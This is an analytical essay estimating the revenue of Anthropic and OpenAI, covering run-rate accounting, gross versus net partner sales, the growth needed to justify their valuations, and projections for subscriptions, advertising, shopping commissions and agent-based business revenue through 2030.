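To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the results (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A company with $100 million of usage fees in 28 days and $50 million of monthly subscription fees would have a run rate of $1.9 billion.

Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, which is less than the September run rate because the quarter includes July and August, when sales were lower.

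A single month is a poor guide to growth. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9% in August and September combined, then by 14% in October alone. If the August–September pace continued for a year, revenue would grow by 70%, while October's pace would multiply it almost fivefold. Anthropic warns that the run rate can be affected by holidays and can include money from customers who turn out to have broken its usage policies. It estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from such customers. The same share of the October run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

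OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of the coming year's usage based on recent data, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. That is $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion in the third quarter. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, about 25% more than in the third quarter. OpenAI could therefore report strong quarterly growth even though its monthly sales had not grown since September.

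### Sales through cloud partners

Many customers use these models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and pay the cloud company. According to You and Bye, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Dina says OpenAI does this for some partner sales.

Either method can be correct. Under US accounting rules, a company counts the full price as revenue if it controls the service until the customer gets it, and only its own share if the partner controls it. Contracts with partners differ, so two companies selling similar products can follow the same rule and report very different revenue.

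Counting partner sales in full would apparently add roughly $20 billion to OpenAI's September run rate, bringing it to about $70 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's $71 billion at the time.

The comparison can also be made on net revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If it sells a share s of its product this way, and the partners keep a share c of what those customers pay, its net revenue is

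net = gross × (1 − s × c)

With s at 50%, Anthropic's September run rate falls from $71 billion to about $64 billion if c is 20%, or $57 billion if c is 40%. Both are still higher than OpenAI's $50 billion. OpenAI's adjustment is larger in dollars because it probably keeps a much smaller part of each partner sale. If it keeps a fifth, for example, a $20 billion gap means customers paid partners $25 billion, of which OpenAI counted $5 billion.

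Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of inflating its run rate in this way. She had an obvious interest in making a rival look smaller. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, replied that neither company's figure would survive a proper audit. At the time, investors still valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic's prospectus has since reported revenue under standard accounting rules, which settles part of the argument but not how to compare the company with OpenAI.

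The choice of method also affects the required revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20, other costs come to $50 and $30 is left as profit. The margin is 30% on gross revenue and 37.5% on net revenue. A valuation that requires $900 billion of gross revenue would require $720 billion of net revenue, because the profit is the same. Assuming a 30% margin for both companies therefore somewhat overstates OpenAI's required revenue relative to Anthropic's, if OpenAI makes as much profit on each sale as Anthropic does.

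### The report of 8 October

On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion lower than investors had understood. The same day, a source confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* (KSL). That evening, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that AI stocks had fallen sharply.

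OpenAI's $50 billion run rate in September was an increase from the just over $40 billion that You and Bye had estimated for August, so OpenAI hadn't lost $20 billion of sales. Most of that gap seems to come from how OpenAI counts partner sales. If investors had understood this, the news should have barely changed their estimates of OpenAI's profit.

Whether OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion or $50 billion could change what investors were willing to pay. OpenAI was then discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times the higher figure but 28 times the lower one. An investor willing to pay only 20 times the run rate would have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion using the lower figure. Anyone who thought OpenAI itself received the full $70 billion would also have overestimated how much it could spend on chips and data centres, which may be why its suppliers' shares fell.

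The figure reported on 4 December was again $50 billion, but this was worse news for OpenAI because this time the way of counting hadn't changed and sales hadn't grown for two months. Sales were also about 20% below the company's expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. People close to OpenAI partly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. But the model came out only in November, so it can hardly explain both months of flat sales.

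### How fast revenue has been growing

You and Bye added together the revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI to measure their combined growth, because Anthropic had taken some of its sales from OpenAI. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August it was $105 billion, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 7.5 in a full year. The sum mixes gross and net revenue, but this distorts the growth rate less than the total, as long as neither company changes its accounting method.

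They offer two explanations for the acceleration. It could be temporary, caused by coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) becoming good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. OpenAI's growth also sped up temporarily after it launched ChatGPT. Its revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of about $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. On this view, revenue will level off once most people who want coding agents have them, unless AI becomes able to do another large category of work.

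The other possibility is that AI won't level off as earlier technologies did, because each improvement in the models opens up new uses before the old ones are exhausted. You and Bye treat each further year of rapid growth as evidence for this. They also point out that, on a very naive extrapolation, AI revenue that tripled every year would equal today's world economy in about six years. If growth stays that fast, AI will have transformed the economy, which will matter far more than the valuations.

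More recent figures fit the temporary explanation better. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, an elevenfold yearly pace, and reached $105 billion about four months later, a sevenfold yearly pace. Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October plus OpenAI's roughly $50 billion makes about $131 billion, so the yearly pace since the end of July has been about 2.4-fold. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts are uncertain. The slowdown is too large to be explained by errors in the dates alone, but three months is too short to tell whether it will last.

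Anthropic's accounts show that its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow further, possibly sharply. Lower prices caused a small part of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

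### How much depends on a few customers

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. If they still make up a quarter of sales, a 50% cut in their spending would lower the company's run rate from $81 billion to about $71 billion, undoing October's growth.

The rest is spread more widely. At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them had spent more than $10 million.

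Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. This measure deducts the spending of customers who left, so few large customers can have left. But it mostly shows how quickly customers can increase their spending, and they can reduce it just as quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time. The cloud companies through which Anthropic makes nearly half its sales also compete with it for users.

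### The growth required and the 2030 milestones

If revenue starts at R₀ and must reach R in n years, the yearly growth required is

g = (R ÷ R₀)^(1/n) − 1

The ten-year requirements were $0.9 trillion for Anthropic at its IPO valuation and $0.75 trillion for OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The table shows the annual growth rate needed to meet them from different starting points, and the revenue each company would have in 2030 if it grew at that rate every year.

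| Starting point | Required in 2036 | Growth a year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter times four: $68 billion | $900 billion | 30% | $191 billion |
| Anthropic, October run rate: $81 billion | $900 billion | 27% | $212 billion |
| Anthropic at the 4 December price, from $68 billion | $1,380 billion | 35% | $226 billion |
| OpenAI, run rate: $50 billion | $750 billion | 31% | $148 billion |
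| OpenAI, third quarter times four: $40 billion | $750 billion | 34% | $129 billion |

Quarterly revenue is the safer starting point for Anthropic, because its run rate jumped so much in a single month. OpenAI's run rate can serve as its starting point, because it has been about $50 billion for two months and doesn't depend on one unusually good month. These starting points give milestones of about $190 billion for Anthropic and $150 billion for OpenAI in 2030, with both growing by about 30% a year.

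Both milestones are probably too low, because growth usually slows as a company gets larger. PitchBook estimated that even Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. If Anthropic's revenue grows by 100%, 60%, 40% and 30% over the next four years, it will reach almost $400 billion in 2030 and need to grow by only 15% a year after that. If it has just $190 billion in 2030, it will have to keep growing by 30% a year for another six years. Amazon, which had $178 billion of revenue in 2017, grew by 22% a year over the next six years.

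Several technology companies have grown by about 30% a year for a decade, but they started with much less revenue than Anthropic has now. Amazon grew by 29% a year from 2005 to 2015, starting at $8.5 billion, and Apple grew by 33% a year over the same period, starting at $14 billion. Growth from around Anthropic's present revenue has been slower, even in the best decades. Amazon grew by 24% a year from 2012 to 2022 (from $61 billion to $514 billion), Alphabet by 18% from 2014 to 2024, and Apple by 15% from 2010 to 2020.

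If Anthropic matched Amazon's growth from 2012 to 2022, it would have about $570 billion of revenue in 2036. On the base assumptions, that justifies a valuation today of about $0.95 trillion, close to what investors paid in May and far below the IPO price. OpenAI's closest comparison is Amazon in 2011, when Amazon had $48 billion of revenue and began a decade of 26% yearly growth. Growth at that rate would justify a valuation for OpenAI of about $0.8 trillion, slightly less than its valuation in the March round.

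These precedents may understate how fast Anthropic can grow, since none of the three companies was growing nearly as fast at that size as Anthropic is now. Nvidia more than doubled its revenue in its 2025 financial year, from $61 billion to $130 billion. If Anthropic doubles its revenue in the next year, the growth it needs over the remaining nine years falls from 30% a year to 23%. That is still higher than the 20% a year Amazon averaged in the nine years after its revenue reached $136 billion, but much closer to it.

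In the short run the requirement is easy to meet. Growth of 30% a year is a little over 2% a month, so Anthropic's 14% jump in October equaled about six months of the required growth. OpenAI needed to reach about $52 billion by the end of November to stay on the required path. It missed that by about $2 billion and its own target by about $12 billion. A few flat months make little difference to whether OpenAI can justify its valuation, unless they are the start of a longer stall. After a full year at $50 billion, it would need to grow by 35% a year for the remaining nine years.

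## Estimating revenue from consumer subscriptions and advertising

Consumers matter far more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and said in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of Claude. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI can earn money from these free users by persuading them to subscribe or by showing them ads, and a few numbers are enough to roughly estimate the revenue from either.

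### Subscribers and what they pay

Yearly subscription revenue is

weekly users × share who pay × average monthly price × 12

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. The audience has grown in bursts. According to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, OpenAI missed its internal target of a billion by the end of 2025, reached 900 million in February and took another five months to pass a billion. It then added 200 million in two months, but still had about 1.2 billion in early December.

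On 2 December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users. This isn't comparable with the more than 50 million it reported in February, because the earlier count covered only consumers and the new one includes business subscriptions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are consumers. If 80 million are, about 6.7% of weekly users have a consumer subscription.

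OpenAI doesn't publish the average price subscribers pay either. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates revenue of $33 to $40 a month per subscriber, but it divides all of OpenAI's revenue by the number of subscribers, so the figure includes sales to businesses and is too high for consumers. The standard plan, Plus, costs $20 a month in the US, and the most expensive, Pro, costs $200. A cheaper plan, Go, started at 399 rupees (less than $5) a month in India in 2025 and at $8 in the US in January 2026.

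Suppose 40 million people subscribe to Go at an average of $6 a month, 38.5 million to Plus at $18, and 1.5 million to Pro at $200. The Plus average is below the US price because subscribers in some countries pay less. Subscriptions would then bring in $14.8 billion a year, or a little over $15 a month per subscriber. Pro users would provide about a quarter of that revenue, despite being fewer than 2% of subscribers. If another 1.5 million people moved from Plus to Pro, revenue would rise to about $18 billion.

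With 80 million subscribers at $15, the formula gives $14.4 billion, a little under 30% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate.

### What $50 billion and $100 billion would take

OpenAI could reach either amount by raising one of the three inputs a lot or all of them by less.

| What changes | For $50 billion a year | For $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price | $52 a month | $104 a month |
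| Only the share who pay | 23% of users | 46% of users |
| Only the number of users | 4.2 billion | 8.3 billion, about the world's population |
| All three | 2 billion users, 12% paying, $17.50 a month | 2.5 billion users, 16% paying, $21 a month |

Only the last row is realistic, and even that would be hard to achieve. Netflix earned $45 billion in 2025, after 18 years of selling streaming, from more than 300 million subscribers paying an average of about $12 a month. To earn $50 billion, OpenAI would need three times its present consumer subscribers at a higher price than Netflix charges. To earn $100 billion, it would need 400 million subscribers, more than Netflix has, at nearly twice Netflix's price.

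Many subscribers also leave, and Rolfes puts the yearly loss at 41%. At that rate, a business with 240 million subscribers has to sign up almost 100 million people a year to stay the same size, which is probably more than the number of consumers who pay now. Some of those sign-ups will be former subscribers coming back.

Cheap plans raise the number of subscribers but can lower revenue. In the US, someone who moves from Plus to Go pays $12 a month less, so OpenAI needs one and a half new Go subscribers to make up for each person who switches. Ad revenue reduces that number, because Go carries ads and Plus doesn't.

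The average price will probably also fall as ChatGPT spreads to poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes the user base as becoming "more global and more diverse". In India, even the Go price was too high to win customers quickly. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of Go, while Google and the phone company Jio gave away 18 months of a paid Gemini plan.

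Google's Gemini is the main reason to doubt that prices will rise much anywhere. Google can put a good chatbot in its search engine and on Android phones for free and cover the cost with advertising profits. According to Rolfes, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year. Few people will pay $20 a month for something only slightly better than a free product, so OpenAI has to keep offering subscribers things that free users can't get.

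Its latest attempt is "dots", agents that work in the background without waiting for a question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they can detect when a recent purchase has become cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. Plus subscribers got dots on 2 December. If dots regularly save people more than $20 a month, they could raise the share of users who pay and reduce cancellations. Dots also use more computing than an occasional chat, so revenue may grow faster than profit.

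### Advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans in the US, and that Plus, Pro and business plans would not have ads. The test began on 9 February, with labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reportedly charged advertisers per view at first, rather than per click, at about $60 per thousand views, well above what Meta usually gets. On 5 May it began letting any US advertiser buy ads through a self-service website.

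| Date (2026) | Yearly run rate of ad sales |
|---|---|
| Late March, about six weeks after launch | $0.1 billion |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the last two figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Online shops spend heavily on ads around Cyber Monday, one of their busiest days of the year. The $2 billion figure is therefore a better guide to ordinary sales, and the run rate may well fall in January.

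OpenAI forecast $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Rolfes. The annual run rate has now passed $2.5 billion, but revenue for the year will be much lower because ads brought in very little before the summer. If sales rose steadily between the dates in the table and stay at the $3 billion annual pace through December, the 2026 total will be a little under $1 billion, roughly a third of the forecast.

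Ads also still add little to OpenAI's total revenue. Its annualized revenue was flat from September to November, although annualized ad sales probably grew by more than $1 billion. OpenAI's other sales may therefore have shrunk slightly, unless rounding hides some growth in the total.

The number of advertisers on ChatGPT has grown faster than its ad revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. Annualized ad revenue only doubled between August and the weeks before the holidays, so average spending per advertiser fell from about $50,000 a year to about $20,000. Small businesses are presumably trying the ads with small budgets, as one would expect soon after OpenAI opened the system to everyone. Google and Meta also earn much of their revenue from small businesses, but those businesses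 keep buying ads because the ads bring in customers.

It isn't clear yet whether ChatGPT's ads get results for advertisers. In late August, several advertising agencies said on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing any, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Those complaints were informal, and the number of advertisers jumped afterwards. A better test would be whether the businesses that joined in the autumn are still buying ads next spring.

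OpenAI's ad sales would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to grow from a $3 billion run rate to $100 billion in four years. Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat the history of Google and Facebook but doesn't think it is doing so (*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026). Google's ad revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2004 to $21 billion in 2008, and Facebook's grew from $3.2 billion in 2011 to $17 billion in 2015. At their pace, OpenAI would earn around $20 billion from ads in 2030, a fifth of its forecast. Rolfes calculates that Google needed about 17 years to reach $100 billion and Meta about 15.

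OpenAI has advantages that earlier advertising companies lacked. It already had 900 million weekly users when it sold its first ad, and businesses now spend far more on online advertising than they did in 2004. Its ad business reached a $1 billion run rate in less than 200 days, while Google, which started its main advertising product in 2000, first sold more than $1 billion of ads in 2003. But a fast start with an existing audience is weak evidence of growth in later years, which depends on earning more from each user.

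### Revenue per user at Meta and Google

Meta earned $196 billion from advertising in 2025, or about $55 for each of the 3.58 billion people who used at least one of its apps on an average day that December. Google's search ads brought in about $225 billion. Google doesn't publish how many people use its search engine, but Rolfes says the company has more than 4.3 billion monthly users, which gives at most about $52 per monthly user.

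About 1.14 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users would see ads if 40 million people subscribe to Go, which has ads, and all other subscribers have ad-free plans. At an ad revenue run rate of $3 billion, OpenAI would earn about $2.60 a year from each of them. Meta earns about 20 times as much per user, though part of the gap exists because Meta counts daily rather than weekly users.

OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion would require $83 per weekly user with today's audience, or $40 with 2.5 billion users. The second figure is below Meta's average, but that average depends heavily on where users live. In 2023, the last year it published this breakdown, Meta earned about $227 per Facebook user in the US and Canada and about $20 in Asia-Pacific. If most of ChatGPT's next billion users live outside rich countries, they will add much less to ad revenue than the first billion could.

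The North American figure is also close to the $240 a year that Plus costs. An American who uses ChatGPT for free could eventually bring in almost as much revenue as a subscriber, but only if OpenAI becomes as good at selling ads as Meta. In Asia, even a subscriber on the cheapest plan pays more than Meta earns from a typical user.

### What an ad in a chatbot is worth

The best argument for chatbot ads is that people explain what they want. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine may be comparing prices or looking for a photograph. The same person might tell a chatbot that they have flat feet, run twice a week and want to spend less than $120. A shoe shop should pay more for an ad in that conversation than for one in the search results, and far more than for one in a feed of friends' photographs. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) makes this case to advertisers,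 saying people arrive "with clear goals" such as choosing business software or planning a renovation. But people also use chatbots to rewrite emails, do homework and talk about their problems, and few of those conversations offer an obvious place for an ad.

A chatbot also has less room for ads. A page of search results can have several above the ordinary links, and a social feed can insert another every few posts as long as the user keeps scrolling. A chatbot usually gives one answer, with perhaps one ad below it. To earn $35 a year from each weekly user at $20 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show each of them 1,750 ads a year, or almost five a day. At $60 per thousand, it would have to show fewer than two a day. Many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day, so reaching $35 depends heavily on the higher price, which advertisers will keep paying only if the ads work.

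OpenAI has less than a year of data on which ads lead to purchases, while Google and Meta have spent well over a decade learning this. The disadvantage should shrink with time, and users' detailed conversations may help OpenAI catch up.

Each answer costs more than an ordinary page of search results, because a large model has to generate it. Rolfes estimates that computing for 910 million free users costs about $2.9 billion, presumably per year, or a little over $3 each. Ad sales at the current run rate would roughly cover that, but the estimate dates from June, and both the audience and the cost of newer features have probably grown since. Ads would be a good business if they brought in $12 per user and costs stayed at $3. But Rolfes expects the profit margin on ads to be no better than OpenAI's overall gross margin of 33%.

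Users' trust could raise or lower the value of these ads. Many people treat a chatbot's answer as advice, so they may also trust a product shown beside it. But they may leave if they suspect that advertisers influence the answers, which OpenAI says they don't. The company said in January that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. This rule protects trust but limits potential ad revenue, since drug companies and insurers are large advertisers.

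### Shopping commissions

A chatbot company could also take a share of what people buy through its chatbot. Online shops worldwide sell more than $6 trillion of goods a year. Assuming a total of $6.5 trillion, if 1% of those sales went through ChatGPT and OpenAI kept 3% of each sale, it would earn about $2 billion a year. If 5% of sales went through ChatGPT, it would earn about $10 billion.

People don't yet buy much this way. AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday this year, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). Commissions may also replace some ad revenue, because a shop that pays OpenAI 3% of every sale has less reason to pay for the ad that led to the sale.

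### Low, middle and high estimates for 2030

The estimates below are for OpenAI alone. Advertising revenue per user is an average over all weekly users, including subscribers who see no ads.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.3 billion | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Share who pay | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Average price a month | $12 | $15 | $20 |
| **Subscriptions** | **$13 billion** | **$36 billion** | **$94 billion** |
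| Ad revenue per weekly user a year | $5 | $12 | $35 |
| **Advertising** | **$7 billion** | **$24 billion** | **$98 billion** |
| **Shopping commissions** | **$0** | **$2 billion** | **$10 billion** |
| **Total** | **$20 billion** | **$62 billion** | **$202 billion** |

In the low case, free competitors hold down prices and ChatGPT's audience hardly grows. Subscriptions bring in slightly less than they probably do now, although ad revenue per user still doubles. The middle case assumes two and a half times as many subscribers as today, paying today's estimated price. It also assumes $12 of ad revenue per user, which is what Facebook earned in 2015. The resulting $24 billion in ad revenue is slightly more than Google earned from ads four years after its ad sales reached $3 billion. In the high case, ad revenue roughly meets OpenAI's forecast, and 390 million subscribers pay the full US price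 of Plus on average.

The high total is less likely than any one of the assumptions behind it, because some of them make others less likely. Rapid growth in users would mostly come from poorer countries, where subscription prices and ad revenue per user are lower. The people most willing to pay for a plan without ads are also likely to be the ones advertisers most want to reach.

Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case, from its low value to its high one, gives the following totals.

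| Assumption | Range | Total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue per weekly user | $5 to $35 | $48 billion to $108 billion |
| Weekly users | 1.3 billion to 2.8 billion | $41 billion to $86 billion |
| Share who pay | 7% to 14% | $51 billion to $76 billion |
| Average price a month | $12 to $20 | $55 billion to $74 billion |
| Shopping commissions | $0 to $10 billion | $60 billion to $70 billion |

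Advertising revenue per user matters most to the estimate, mainly because so little is known about it. OpenAI earns less than $3 per user and Meta about $55, and ten months of sales are too few to show how much of that gap a chatbot can close. The number of users matters second most because it affects revenue from both subscriptions and ads. Rolfes would look in OpenAI's prospectus for the price per thousand views, the share of viewers who click and the share of advertisers who keep buying. Those figures would narrow the range of estimates more than another announcement about subscriber numbers.

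OpenAI needs about $150 billion of revenue in 2030 to stay on course for its valuation. In the middle case, consumers and advertisers provide about two-fifths of that, and the remaining $88 billion has to come from businesses. In the low case, businesses would have to provide $130 billion.

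## Estimating revenue from business customers and agents, and the total

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and about half of OpenAI's. Businesses can pay far more than consumers because they can use money they now spend on wages.

### How businesses pay

The simplest way for a company to buy AI is by the seat, at a fixed monthly price for each employee who uses it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a research firm, lists Claude's Team plan at $25 a month for a standard seat and $125 for one with higher usage limits. Revenue from seats is predictable, but the number of employees limits it. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 people. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $113 million a year, or 0.14% of Anthropic's October run rate.

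Developers instead pay by the token, the unit of text a model processes, which is about three or four characters long. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Writing costs more because a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but has to repeat its calculations for every token it writes.

Agents use many more tokens than chatbots. An agent makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again, often dozens of times, and each time it rereads a growing record of what it has done. A company's spending therefore rises with the amount of work it gives agents, even if its staff stays the same size. Anthropic's contracts with large companies charge for each seat and for the tokens used.

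Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions, including those of individuals, brought in the other $6.9 billion. The 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 in the year to September provided 74% of that year's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, according to Rijo. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, roughly $230 each.

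Few of these customers have promised to keep spending. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or about two months of sales at its October run rate.

OpenAI's finance chief said in an interview that business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up half the company's revenue, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). That means quarterly revenue from businesses rose from $2.5 billion to about $5 billion, while consumer revenue rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion.

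This split suggests that $14.4 billion a year was too low an estimate of OpenAI's present revenue from consumer subscriptions. Half of a $50 billion run rate is $25 billion, and only $2 billion to $3 billion of that half comes from ads. Either the average consumer pays more than $20 a month, or nearly all of the 100 million subscribers are consumers. At an average price of $20 a month instead of $15, the middle estimate of consumer revenue in 2030 rises from $62 billion to $74 billion. OpenAI would then need $76 billion from businesses that year instead of $88 billion, so its business revenue would have to triple in four years.

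### Coding and the growth of 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*. In *How Anthropic makes money*, a Morningstar interview from before the prospectus came out, Rolfes named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the biggest cause of this growth. Claude Code went on sale as a preview in February 2025, and its run rate had passed $2.5 billion a year later.

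That was about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time, but coding as a whole must have been a larger share, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools, which buy it by the token. A November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers put Anthropic's share at 54% of spending on AI for coding and 40% of business spending on language models, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic.

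Office workers who don't write code spend much less. They average under $75 a month on Claude's plan for large companies, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI came to the same market later. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, it had a difficult first half of the year, when its coding agent, Codex, attracted little attention. Sales picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI attributes the recent growth in business sales to coding, cybersecurity and its dots agents.

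Programming suits agents unusually well because the work is all text and an agent can run a program to see whether it works. Contracts and marketing plans can't be tested as quickly, so the speed at which coding agents spread may not predict how fast agents will spread in other office work.

Coding is also a limited market. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, puts the number of software developers in the world at 27 million to 47 million. If employers pay them an average of $40,000 a year, which is a guess, their wages total between $1.1 trillion and $1.9 trillion. If agents did half the work covered by a wage bill of $1.5 trillion, and AI companies charged a quarter of the wages saved, the companies would collect about $190 billion a year. That is well short of what Anthropic and OpenAI need in 2036.

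### Estimating agent revenue from wages

The same calculation works for any kind of job:

revenue = W × a × s

W is the yearly wage bill for work that agents could do, a is the share of that work they take over, and s is the share of the wage savings that the employer pays to the AI company. For example, if an accounts department's wages are $1 million a year and agents take over 30% of the work, the employer saves $300,000. If it pays $60,000 of that to the AI company, s is 20%.

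The International Labour Organization estimates that labour income is a little over half of world output, or more than $60 trillion a year. Perhaps a third of it pays for work done mainly at a computer. With software development excluded, $20 trillion is a reasonable round figure for W, though it could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. The table shows the resulting revenue for all AI companies together, in billions of dollars a year.

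| Share of the work automated | 5% of the saving | 10% of the saving | 20% of the saving | 30% of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 20% | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 40% | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

AI companies could bring in several hundred billion dollars without automating much work if they kept a good part of the saving. They would collect $400 billion by automating a tenth of the work and keeping 20% of the saving, but if they kept only 5%, they would have to automate two-fifths of the work. For comparison, they would need about 440 million office workers at $75 a month each to bring in $400 billion.

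At today's token prices, AI companies may keep a very small share of what their customers save. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, which costs 48 cents with Opus 5.5. Rolfes values ten minutes of an employee's time at $17, so if the agent saves ten minutes, Anthropic gets less than 3% of the saving. If it saves an hour, Anthropic gets less than 0.5%. To keep 20% of even the ten-minute saving, Anthropic would have to charge $3.40. Long tasks use far more tokens than this, so the real share is probably higher, but what an AI company can charge for tokens depends mostly on its competitors' prices and has no direct connection with the wages a customer saves.

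The customer also saves less than the wages, because an employee has to deal with the agent's mistakes. Rolfes assumes that Opus 4.8, the version on sale in July, succeeded nine times out of ten at 60 cents an attempt, and that each failure wasted ten minutes of an employee's time. On those assumptions, a completed task cost $2.56 on average, of which $1.89 was the employee's time.

### Evidence from business use and profits

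A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

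These figures leave plenty of room for growth, but they don't fit well with the idea that customers already save several times what they pay. Anthropic's whole run rate plus the business half of OpenAI's comes to about $106 billion. If that were 20% of the saving, customers would be saving $530 billion a year, and more companies would probably notice it in their profits as AI spending multiplied.

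Part of the explanation is that the surveys count companies regardless of how much they spend on AI, so a few thousand heavy users could be saving a great deal without noticeably changing McKinsey's percentage. Some businesses may also use AI to produce more with the same staff, and others may pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices. A more worrying possibility is that many are paying for experiments that haven't saved anything yet. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of usage costs, and the research firm advises its clients to resist long contracts.

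### Price cuts, open-weight models and competing suppliers

In July, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Rolfes wrote that month that if Anthropic or OpenAI cut the price of its best models by 15% or more before September, the market would be in a price war. He gave Anthropic a 70% chance of holding its price. Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper than Opus 4.8, a larger cut than his threshold, though it may have come after his deadline.

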